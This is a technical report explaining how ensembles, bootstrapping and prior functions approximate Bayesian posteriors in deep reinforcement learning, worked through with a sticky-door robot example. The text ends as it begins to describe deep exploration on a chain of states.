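# Ensembles and bootstrapping as approximate posteriors in deep reinforcement learning

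## Background: uncertainty about the environment, posteriors and ensembles

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this learning. An agent with little experience cannot know exactly how its environment works, and its best next action often depends on how uncertain it is. Bayesian statistics describes this uncertainty exactly with a probability distribution, called the posterior, that is updated with data. The posterior can rarely be computed for neural networks, so practitioners train several networks for the same task, called an ensemble, and use the disagreement between them in its place.

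### A robot and a sticky door

Suppose a robot in a corridor has to get into a room. It can push a sticky door, which opens with probability $p$. If the door opens, the robot enters the room and earns a reward of 1; if not, it earns nothing and stays in the corridor. It can also take a longer route, which always gets it into the room but earns only 0.9. An episode, which is one complete run of the task, ends when the robot reaches the room.

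This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of an environment. It consists of states (corridor, room), actions (push, go round), rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that gets through on its third push has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

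The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Under the policy "always push", the value of a push satisfies

$$Q = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0.9\,Q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q = \frac{p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.75, pushing is worth 0.97 and beats the detour. If $p$ is below about 0.47, the detour wins.

A robot that does not know $p$ cannot solve this equation, so it learns from single steps. After each step it forms a temporal-difference (TD) target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted estimated value of what comes next. If its current estimate for pushing is 0.8, a failed push gives the target $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and a successful one gives 1. The robot then moves its estimate a little towards that target. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, this target is available at every step,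 while the full return is available only once the episode ends. Q-learning, a common variant, uses the value of the best next action in the target, and a deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained that way.

The robot could also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. Here the model would be an estimate of $p$. The usual reason for learning a model, given in Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that learning values or policies directly can require a great many trials in the real environment. An agent with a model can replace some of those trials with simulated ones.

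### An exact posterior

Suppose the robot has pushed the door four times and got through three times. The obvious estimate of $p$ is 0.75, but four pushes are not many, and a door with $p = 0.5$ could easily have behaved the same way. Bayes' rule turns that remark into numbers. In the notation of *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), with $\mathcal{P}$ for the environment's transition probabilities and $h$ for the history so far,

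$$P(\mathcal{P} \mid h) \propto P(h \mid \mathcal{P})\,P(\mathcal{P}).$$

The last factor is the prior, the distribution over environments before any data is observed. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed history in that environment.

Under a uniform prior, every $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The likelihood of three successes and one failure is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which integrates to $\tfrac14 - \tfrac15 = \tfrac1{20}$ over the interval, so the posterior density is $20\,p^3(1-p)$. This is the Beta(4,2) distribution, which has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1); each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. With 300 successes in 400 pushes, the posterior would be Beta(301,101), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.02.

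Each value of $p$ defines a different Markov decision process, so the posterior over $p$ is also a posterior over environments. The formula for $Q$ turns it into a posterior over values as well. After four pushes, Beta(4,2) gives a probability of about 16 per cent that $p$ is below the break-even point and the detour is the better plan, a possibility that the single estimate 0.75 does not show.

The same counting method works for any environment small enough to write down as a table. In *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (1999), Dearden and colleagues kept a posterior over whole Markov decision processes using the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. Each observed transition raises one count, and the counts define the posterior. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues survey the large literature that grew from this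 work, including methods that put the prior on the environment and others that put it directly on the value function or the policy.

### Why the calculation fails for neural networks

In a network the unknown quantity is the vector of weights $\theta$. Bayes' rule still applies:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is hard to compute for a neural network. In the door example, it was an integral over one number and came to $\tfrac1{20}$. For a network, it is an integral over every possible setting of perhaps millions of weights, with no closed form, and the posterior has many separate peaks. Murphy's overview notes that the posterior can still be computed exactly when the reward is linear in known features with Gaussian noise, but that a logistic model already needs approximation and neural networks are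 harder still.

One can try to sample from the posterior without computing the denominator. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this about as faithfully as anyone had managed for practical networks. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior and records where it goes. One sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 TPU devices, Google's processors for machine learning. They presented the method as a research tool and did not recommend it for everyday use.

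Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report in *Position* that drawing samples from a good starting point takes about as long as the ordinary training that found it; older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. They also concede that nobody can guarantee such a sampler has converged in a large network, and that predicting with all the samples can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with one network. Most of their evidence comes from supervised tasks such as image classification, where the dataset is fixed. An agent's data grow as it acts and its TD targets shift as it learns, so it would presumably have to keep drawing new samples.

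A posterior over values is also hard to compute. In *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017) derived the Bayesian update for the optimal Q-function and found that it also involves the unknown transition probabilities, which makes it intractable in large problems. They replaced it with ten Q-functions, initialized with different random weights and trained with ordinary TD updates.

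### What practitioners do instead

The standard way to approximate a posterior with an ensemble is to train $N$ networks, give each a weight of $1/N$, and use the spread of their predictions, usually the standard deviation at one input, as the measure of uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) established this method for supervised learning, with five networks as the recommended default. The method does not compute a posterior probability for any network. The equal weights are a convention, and the ensemble matches the true posterior only in special cases.

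The ensemble members have to differ. Large networks do so even when trained on identical data, because different random starting weights lead to different solutions. But the door model is a single number, so five members fitted to the same four pushes would all estimate 0.75. The statistical bootstrap makes them differ by fitting each member to four pushes drawn with replacement from the original four. One resample may contain four successes and another only two, so the estimates scatter around 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The exact posterior's standard deviation was 0.18, so the bootstrap approximates it fairly well in this case.

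The word "bootstrap" has two meanings in reinforcement learning. It can mean using one value estimate in the target for another, as with the 0.8 in the robot's TD target, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* defines it this way. It can also mean resampling, as it does in statistics and in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). From here on, this report uses the word only for resampling. Bootstrapped DQN is named after resampling, but Chen and colleagues point out that in its Atari experiments every ensemble member trained on the same samples and only the starting weights differed.

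### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone tossing a coin of unknown bias may be unsure how biased the coin is and how the next toss will land. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which environment is the true one. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment itself and remains when the bias is known exactly. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.22 after one head and one tail, and 0.035 after a hundred of each, but the next toss is still as unpredictable as it was at the start.

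Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can occur separately. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an agent can be uncertain about an environment with no randomness because it has not yet explored all of it. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and the randomness that the policy adds to the TD targets as sources of aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning.

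An ensemble can report both if each member predicts a distribution instead of a single number. Let member $m$ predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means, the variance of the equally weighted mixture is

$$\frac1N\sum_m \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac1N\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the noise that the members predict, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose three dynamics models predict that a push will move a box by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise term is 0.010 and the disagreement term is 0.027, so nearly three quarters of the variance comes from disagreement, which more data should remove.

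### Why a distribution of returns is not a posterior

In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained an agent to predict the whole distribution of the return, where a Q-function gives only its average. The agent reached the best scores of the time on a number of Atari games. As they note, the distribution it learns for each action describes chance within one environment, though it is easily mistaken for a Bayesian's uncertainty about which environment the agent is in.

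Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a coin to show the difference between a posterior and a learned distribution of outcomes. As heads and tails accumulate in equal numbers, the posterior over the probability of heads narrows around one half. The learned distribution converges to equal mass at 0 and 1, and further tosses do not narrow it.

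An agent loses reward if it explores using the distribution of returns instead of its posterior over average returns. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possibility from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that already knows the reward distributions of two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always gives $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ below one half. The posterior has no remaining uncertainty, so correct Thompson sampling always takes the certain reward. An agent that samples from the return distribution instead draws a 1 for the gamble half the time and therefore chooses it. Its expected loss over $T$ decisions is at least $\tfrac12(\tfrac12-\epsilon)T$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.2 per decision, and more data does not reduce the loss because the return distribution does not narrow.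 The opposite mistake also does harm, because a risk-sensitive agent needs the return distribution, which a posterior over averages does not provide.

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a procedure that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The procedure draws one environment from the posterior, computes the distribution of returns in it, and averages over that distribution to get one sample of the value. Repeating this with new environments gives the epistemic distribution of the value. Some agents now estimate both kinds of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the width of the predicted return distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty, and variation across the ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty.

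### Two kinds of ensemble and three uses

An ensemble of value functions holds several estimates of $Q$. An ensemble of dynamics models instead holds several estimates of how the environment behaves, and the agent still has to plan with them or train on transitions they simulate before it can act. Dynamics models learn from observed transitions, while a value function's TD target includes an estimate that may be wrong.

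Disagreement about dynamics does not translate directly into disagreement about value. Three dynamics models might assign the door success probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which give pushing values of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. The probabilities span a range of 0.2 but the values only 0.04, and pushing is the preferred action under all three models.

An agent can use either kind of ensemble by picking one member and acting on it, as in Thompson sampling. The agent of Osband and colleagues draws one Q-function at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. An agent can also average over the members. Chen and colleagues let the members vote on each action. With dynamics models, a common method is to choose a member at random for each simulated step, so that the predictions come from the equally weighted mixture.

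The third use is to make the agent cautious where the ensemble members disagree. An agent trained inside a learned model tends to exploit the model's errors, so its plans work less well in reality than the model predicts. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe methods that give uncertain predictions less weight, penalise them or discard them. Chen and colleagues use the spread among members for the opposite purpose, adding a multiple of it to the average value to draw the agent towards actions it knows little about.

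The choice between caution and curiosity depends largely on how the agent gets its data. In online learning, the agent keeps acting in the environment while it learns, so a robot that overestimates the value of pushing the door will push it and discover the mistake. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so the same mistake can go uncorrected until the robot is deployed.

Three test suites recur in this research. The Atari suite consists of several dozen old console games, which the agent usually plays from screen pixels. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper or a running "cheetah". D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets for offline learning, many recorded on MuJoCo tasks by policies of varying skill.

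## When an ensemble is a sample from the posterior

Giving every ensemble member a weight of $1/N$ makes sense if the members are independent draws from the posterior. The average of their predictions then estimates the posterior mean, and their spread estimates the posterior standard deviation. Whether a trained network is such a draw depends on the randomness in its training. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a simple training recipe produces exact posterior draws. Most deep ensembles leave out parts of that recipe, and in simple cases one can calculate the effect of each omission.

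### The bootstrap and its Bayesian reading

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a result would vary from one dataset to the next. The histogram of results from many resamples is not formally a posterior, since nobody has specified a prior, though it is tempting to read it as one.

*Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (Hjort, 1991) showed that the mistake is small. Hjort puts a prior on the whole unknown distribution of the data and gives that prior the weight of a chosen number of imaginary observations. As that number shrinks to zero, the exact posterior becomes the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981. Rubin's scheme keeps every data point and gives each a random weight, which is an exponential random number divided by the sum of those numbers over all points. Efron's resampling is a coarser version that uses whole-number counts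 instead of continuous weights. Hjort proved that with enough data the two bootstraps and the exact posterior agree to first order.

Under Rubin's weighting of the robot's four pushes at the sticky door, the total weight on the three successes follows a Beta(3,1) distribution. Its standard deviation is 0.19, closer to the exact posterior's 0.18 than the 0.22 from Efron's resampling is. Its mean is still 0.75, while the posterior's is 0.67.

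The remaining difference is the prior, which can be restored by adding artificial data. Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, pointed out that if the robot adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record, the Bayesian bootstrap gives exactly Beta(4,2). The same method works for any finite list of outcomes. When the list is too long to include every outcome once, they suggest sampling a limited number of artificial points from a prior distribution. The number of points then sets the strength of the prior.

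Without artificial data, a bootstrap cannot produce an outcome that has never occurred. Suppose the robot has pushed the door once and failed. Every resample consists of that one failure, so every estimate of $p$ is 0 and the spread is 0. The posterior under a uniform prior is Beta(1,2), with mean 0.33 and standard deviation 0.24. *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data* quotes Rubin as warning that both the ordinary and the Bayesian bootstrap assume the data already contain every possible distinct value.

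When an agent chooses its own data, bootstrapping only from what it has observed can permanently stop it from trying the better action. Osband and Van Roy give an example with two actions. The first always gives a small reward $\epsilon$, while the second gives a reward of 1 with probability $2\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is twice as large. An agent that tries each action once will, with probability $1-2\epsilon$, see $\epsilon$ from the first and 0 from the second. Every resample repeats those two values, so the agent never tries the second action again. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this happens in 98 per cent of runs. In their simulations, three variants of the bootstrap generally failed without artificial data, and adding two artificial observations was enough to get the agent exploring.

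To extend Rubin's method from a success rate to a neural network, one can train each member with random weights on its data points. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) mentions this reading of the method, in which the weights randomise the training objective. But Rubin's weights are a draw from the posterior over the *data distribution*, and a practitioner usually wants a posterior over the network's parameters. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) notes that refitting a parametric model with random weights does not sample its posterior exactly and has no place for a prior.

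### Perturb and fit

A different way of randomising the training does work exactly, at least for linear models. Suppose the labels follow $y_i = \theta^\top x_i + \epsilon_i$ with noise $\epsilon_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$, and the prior on the weights is $N(\bar\theta, \lambda I)$. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and let

$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda} I .$$

The posterior is then Gaussian with mean $A^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y + \frac{1}{\lambda}\bar\theta\right)$ and covariance $A^{-1}$.

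Osband and colleagues obtain a draw from this posterior by optimisation alone. For each member, add fresh noise to the labels, $\tilde y_i \sim N(y_i, \sigma^2)$, and draw a weight vector from the prior, $\tilde\theta \sim N(\bar\theta, \lambda I)$. Then find the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i (\tilde y_i - \theta^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert^2 .$$

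The member fits a noisy copy of the data while the penalty pulls it towards a random guess.

The proof takes a few lines. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\hat\theta = A^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top \tilde y + \frac{1}{\lambda}\tilde\theta\right).$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian. Replacing $\tilde y$ and $\tilde\theta$ by their means $y$ and $\bar\theta$ gives its mean, which is the posterior mean. For the covariance, the label noise contributes $\frac{1}{\sigma^4}X^\top(\sigma^2 I)X = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X$ and the prior draw contributes $\frac{1}{\lambda^2}(\lambda I) = \frac{1}{\lambda}I$. These sum to $A$, so the covariance is $A^{-1}AA^{-1} = A^{-1}$.

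The smallest example that has a direction without data has two weights, each with prior $N(0,1)$, and one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = (1,0)$, with noise variance 1. The posterior precision matrix $A$ is then diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so the posterior has mean $(1,0)$ and variances $\tfrac12$ and 1. The second weight keeps its prior distribution because the observation doesn't depend on it.

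To perturb and fit, draw a noisy label $\tilde y = 2 + e$ and a prior guess $(t_1, t_2)$, then minimise

$$(2 + e - \theta_1)^2 + (\theta_1 - t_1)^2 + (\theta_2 - t_2)^2 .$$

The solution is $\theta_1 = (2 + e + t_1)/2$ and $\theta_2 = t_2$. The first weight has mean 1 and variance $(1+1)/4 = \tfrac12$, and the second has mean 0 and variance 1. These means and variances match the posterior's. For instance, with $e = 0.4$ and the guess $(-0.6,\ 1.3)$, the member ends at $(0.9,\ 1.3)$.

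Leaving out an ingredient shows what it does. Every procedure in the table penalises distance either from a prior draw or from zero, as in ordinary weight decay.

| How each member is trained | Variance of first weight | Variance of second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noisy label, pulled towards a prior draw | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original label, pulled towards a prior draw | 0.25 | 1 |
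| Noisy label, pulled towards zero | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bootstrap resample, pulled towards zero | 0 | 0 |

With a single data point, the bootstrap has no spread, because every resample is identical. Weight decay towards zero does damage even when the labels are noisy, because it drives the second weight to 0 in every member, although the data contain no information about that weight.

The trick is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) calls it "sample-then-optimise" and credits Papandreou and Yuille (2010). That work also changes the objective so that the label noise enters through the penalty. The penalty's gradient can be computed exactly at every step, so training on small batches of data is less noisy, at least at the start. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024)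 connects the method to a formula that starts from a prior draw and corrects it. In the notation used here, the formula is

$$\hat\theta = \tilde\theta + \lambda X^\top(\sigma^2 I + \lambda XX^\top)^{-1}(\tilde y - X\tilde\theta).$$

The correction is a linear combination of the observed inputs, the rows of $X$, so it does not change the prior draw in any direction orthogonal to all of them. This is why $t_2$ kept its prior value in the example.

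Even exact draws can give a poor estimate when there are only a few of them. For Gaussian draws, the variance estimated from five members has a standard error of about 70 per cent of the true value, and with ten members it is still 47 per cent. The lemma also assumes that $\sigma^2$ and $\lambda$ are known, that training reaches the minimum, and that the labels are fixed numbers with independent noise. TD targets do not meet this last condition.

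### Anchors and prior functions

There are two ways to pull each ensemble member towards a prior draw. The direct way is an anchored ensemble, in which each member has its own random anchor $\tilde\theta$ and the training loss penalises the distance between the member's weights and that anchor.

The alternative is a prior function. Draw $\tilde\theta$ as before, but use it to define a fixed function $f_{\tilde\theta}$ that never trains. Add a trainable function $f_\theta$ to it, fit the sum to the noisy labels, and penalise the size of $\theta$ alone:

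$$\sum_i \left(\tilde y_i - f_{\tilde\theta}(x_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

In the linear case, this is the anchored problem with the variables renamed. In the numerical example, the prior function is $-0.6x_1 + 1.3x_2$ and the noisy label is 2.4, so the trainable part has to fit $2.4 + 0.6 = 3$. The penalty limits its first weight to 1.5, and its second weight stays at 0. Adding these to the prior function's weights gives $(0.9,\ 1.3)$, the same draw as before.

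In a neural network the two methods differ, and neither gives an exact posterior draw. Osband and colleagues found that prior functions worked much better than anchoring in the agents they built for exploration. They suggest that a penalty on a huge number of weights may have little control over the output, whereas a prior function acts on the output directly. With a prior function, the starting weights also no longer have to serve as the prior, so the designer can choose ones that train well. Their deep agents also depart from the lemma by resampling the data instead of adding Gaussian noise, so that the amount of noise can differ from state to state.

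### Starting weights as an accidental prior

Many deep ensembles have no anchors, prior functions or label noise. Their members all train on the same data until they fit it closely, and differ only because of their random starting weights. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calculates this difference for a linear model with more weights than data points and no noise in the labels.

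The gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2$ is $X^\top(Xw - y)$, which is again a combination of the observed inputs. Training therefore moves the weights only along the observed inputs. Whatever part of the starting vector $w_0$ lies at right angles to all of them is still there at the end:

$$w_\infty = P w_0 + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y, \qquad P = I - X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X .$$

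The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the directions without data. If the starting weights are drawn from $N(0, a^2 I)$, the members' predictions at an input $x$ have variance $a^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. Under a prior $N(0,\lambda I)$, the correct posterior variance is $\lambda\lVert Px\rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is therefore $a^2/\lambda$ times the correct one, and people choose $a$ to make training run smoothly.

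In the two-weight example, $P$ removes the first coordinate and keeps the second, so every member ends at 2 for the first weight and at its own starting value for the second. With $a = 0.1$, the variance of the second weight across the ensemble is 0.01, but the posterior variance is 1. The ensemble therefore implies a typical error of about 0.1 in that weight, which is ten times too small. With $a = 10$, it would be ten times too large. The ensemble is also wrong about the first weight because the labels are noisy. The posterior for that weight has mean 1 and variance $\tfrac12$, but every member has a value of exactly 2.

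Young checked the formula by training ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights, on 20 data points. Across starting scales spanning more than two orders of magnitude, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent. The measured variance equalled the true posterior variance only where $a^2$ equalled $\lambda$. At that setting the starting vector is a draw from the prior, and the procedure becomes sample-then-optimise without the label noise.

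The factor $a^2/\lambda$ is the same for every input, so such an ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from most to least uncertain. That is probably enough when a practitioner multiplies the spread by a coefficient tuned on the task, but not when someone needs the actual size of the uncertainty, for instance to estimate the probability of a bad outcome.

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, split the variance of a trained network's prediction into two parts. One comes from the training procedure, meaning the starting weights and the order of the data, and the other from which data happened to be collected. Ensemble members trained on the same data differ only through the procedure, so their disagreement does not measure the effect of having limited data. Averaging five of them divides the procedure's part of the variance by five and leaves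 the dataset's part unchanged. Estimating the dataset's part by ordinary resampling would mean drawing many resamples and retraining several times on each, which usually takes too much computation with large networks. Huang and colleagues propose two methods that need less. One uses the theory of very wide networks to calculate how the prediction responds to changes in the data. The other splits the data into a few batches and retrains on each, which takes about as much computation as building an ensemble.

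### When disagreement vanishes and uncertainty does not

The starting weights still affect the trained network because a single dataset has many equally good solutions. Young also considers the opposite case, where the training objective has only one best solution. This happens when a network is trained on many small datasets so that it can take a new dataset as input and directly output a prediction.

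Suppose such a network is trained on records from thousands of sticky doors, with success probabilities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, to predict the next push from the previous ones. After three successes in four pushes, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the posterior mean, 0.67. Given enough capacity and training, every member of an ensemble will converge to 0.67, and their disagreement will go to zero. But the door's success probability $p$ is still uncertain, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.18. If the members were true posterior draws, one might predict 0.5 and another 0.8, and they would keep disagreeing until the robot had pushed the door many more times.

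Young's theorem gives the general result that if training brings every ensemble member to the unique best predictor, any reasonable measure of their disagreement falls to zero, even though the data still leave the same uncertainty. In an experiment with eight small networks and a fact that the training data never revealed, the true uncertainty was 0.368 on an information scale. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, even as its predictions improved.

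This theorem does not cover a deep ensemble trained once on one dataset. The projection formula describes that case more closely. Young expects practical ensembles, with their limited training and early stopping, to fall between the two cases.

### Random features

A neural network also learns its own features, whereas a linear model's features are fixed. Random-feature models fall between the two. Each has a hidden layer of $D$ random features that stay fixed, and only the output weights are trained. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied ensembles of these models with more features than data points. The output weights start at zero, so Young's leftover starting weights play no part, and the members differ only in their features.

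They first proved that averaging infinitely many of these models gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among the members is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, and its definition doesn't involve a posterior.

The Bayesian reading survives in one special case. Let $k(x,x')$ be the average product of a feature's values at two inputs, $K$ the matrix of these values for the $n$ training inputs, and $k_n(x)$ the vector of values between $x$ and the training inputs. If the features behave like independent Gaussian draws, the variance among members is

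$$\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{D - n - 1}\; r^2(x), \qquad r^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top K^{-1}k_n(x).$$

The quantity $r^2(x)$ is exactly the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with covariance $k$. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and is the standard exact method for small regression problems. So the ensemble variance again ranks inputs correctly but has the wrong scale. Doubling all the labels multiplies the ensemble variance by four, and with six data points, going from 200 features to 2,000 divides it by about ten. Neither change affects the Gaussian process's posterior variance.

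With more realistic features, the ensemble's variance can even fail to rank test inputs in the same order as the Gaussian process variance. Dern and colleagues give a counterexample with one data point and one feature, in which two test inputs have the same Gaussian process variance but the ensemble's variance at one is $16/9$ times its variance at the other. This happens because the feature's value at a test input depends on its values at the training inputs. Such dependence is hard to avoid for ReLU features, which are zero below a threshold and linear above it, because when the inputs have few dimensions, a few values determine the whole feature. In their experiments with ReLU features, the two variances differed substantially across the input range.

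It is unclear how much of this carries over to trained networks. On a dataset of Californian house prices, ensembles of ordinary neural networks did about as well as single larger networks, as the theory predicts. But two large ensembles agreed much more closely than two large single networks did, which the theory does not predict. Dern and colleagues suspect that the large single networks were less stable to train, but did not investigate this further.

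### Restoring the prior in wide networks

One can repair a wide network in much the same way as the two-weight model. As a network's width goes to infinity, training becomes linear, and the trained network $f_\infty$ has a closed form in terms of the untrained network $f_0$:

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(y - f_0(X)\right).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Like the earlier formula for perturb and fit, this one adds a correction from the data to a random draw. The random draw $f_0$ has covariance $\kappa$, and Bayes' rule would use $\kappa$ in the correction as well, but the formula uses $\Theta$. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, because the two kernels differ,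 the trained ensemble as it stands is not a sample from any posterior of the standard form.

The kernel $\Theta$ equals $\kappa$, which comes from the last layer, plus a contribution from the earlier layers. The ensemble's variance is at least the posterior variance under the prior $\kappa$, because Bayes' rule uses the correction that leaves the least variance. It is at most the posterior variance under the prior $\Theta$, because that prior includes the earlier layers' contribution and the ensemble's starting draw does not. A wide ensemble can therefore be overconfident relative to the prior $\Theta$, but not relative to $\kappa$. For example, suppose there is one data point and one test input, $\kappa$ is 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, and the earlier layers add 1 and 0.9 to these values. The ensemble's variance at the test input is then 0.79, compared with posterior variances of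 0.75 under $\kappa$ and 1.02 under $\Theta$.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) supplies the missing part of each member's prior by adding a prior function, a fixed random function whose covariance equals the earlier layers' contribution. The starting draw then has covariance $\Theta$, the two kernels match, and every trained member is an exact posterior draw. Zanger and colleagues extend the idea to random network distillation, a method that needs less compute, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random network and its error measures novelty. They prove that in wide networks half the squared error has the same distribution as the variance of an ordinary ensemble, and that with a modified random target, the errors are posterior draws.

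These guarantees hold in a limit where networks no longer learn features, so they establish little about the networks people train. The prior $\Theta$ is also chosen for convenience, and a robot's designer would have no reason to believe that value functions look like draws from it.

### Posteriors with several peaks

The linear results leave out the best argument for ensembles, because a linear-Gaussian posterior has a single peak and a neural network's posterior has many. A method that explores only around one peak can miss the others, but independently trained networks have a good chance of finding several.

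A one-weight model shows the argument's strength and its limit. Suppose the model predicts $w^2$ at one input and $w$ at another, and a nearly noiseless observation at the first input is 1. Then $w$ is close to either 1 or $-1$. Under a $N(0,1)$ prior the two are equally likely, so the posterior variance at the second input is about 1. An approximation built around either solution gives a variance near zero there. In an ensemble, members that start above zero converge to 1 and those that start below zero converge to $-1$, so symmetric starting weights give the correct variance.

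If the prior is $N(1,1)$ instead, Bayes' rule puts 88 per cent of the probability on $w = 1$, and the posterior variance at the second input falls to 0.42. A plain ensemble with symmetric starting weights still splits evenly between the two peaks, so its variance stays at 1. The share of members that ends at each peak depends on where training started.

Anchoring closes most of the gap between the ensemble without a prior and the posterior. If each member is pulled weakly towards its own draw from $N(1,1)$, it settles at whichever solution is nearer to that draw. This puts 84 per cent of the members at 1 and gives a variance of 0.53. Unlike in the linear case, the ensemble is not an exact sample from the posterior.

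## Random value functions for exploration

An agent can explore by sampling one value function from its posterior, or an approximation of it, acting as if that function were true, and later sampling another. In some tasks, this finds rewards exponentially faster than random trial and error. Bootstrapped DQN brought this method to neural networks, though later experiments showed that much of its success on Atari games had another cause.

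### Thompson sampling

This rule is a form of Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent acts on a random draw from its posterior, so it takes each action with the probability that the action is best, without having to calculate that probability.

After four pushes at the sticky door, the probability that the detour was the better plan was about 16 per cent. A robot that makes a new draw for each episode therefore takes the detour in about 16 per cent of episodes and pushes in the rest. After 300 successes in 400 pushes, that probability is almost zero, so the robot almost never takes the detour.

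The most common alternative is $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action that it estimates is best. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the robot would still choose at random in one decision out of ten after 400 pushes. Practitioners usually lower $\epsilon$ over time, but on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

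Researchers compare exploration methods by their regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start.

### Why exploration has to be deep

At the door, the agent learns something from a single decision, but in longer tasks it may need many correct decisions in a row before it learns anything. Consider a chain of $N$ states in which the agent starts each episode in the first state and has $N$ moves. Moving right takes it one state further, and moving right from the last state earns a reward of 1. No other move earns a reward, and an agent that moves left even once runs out of moves before it can earn the reward.

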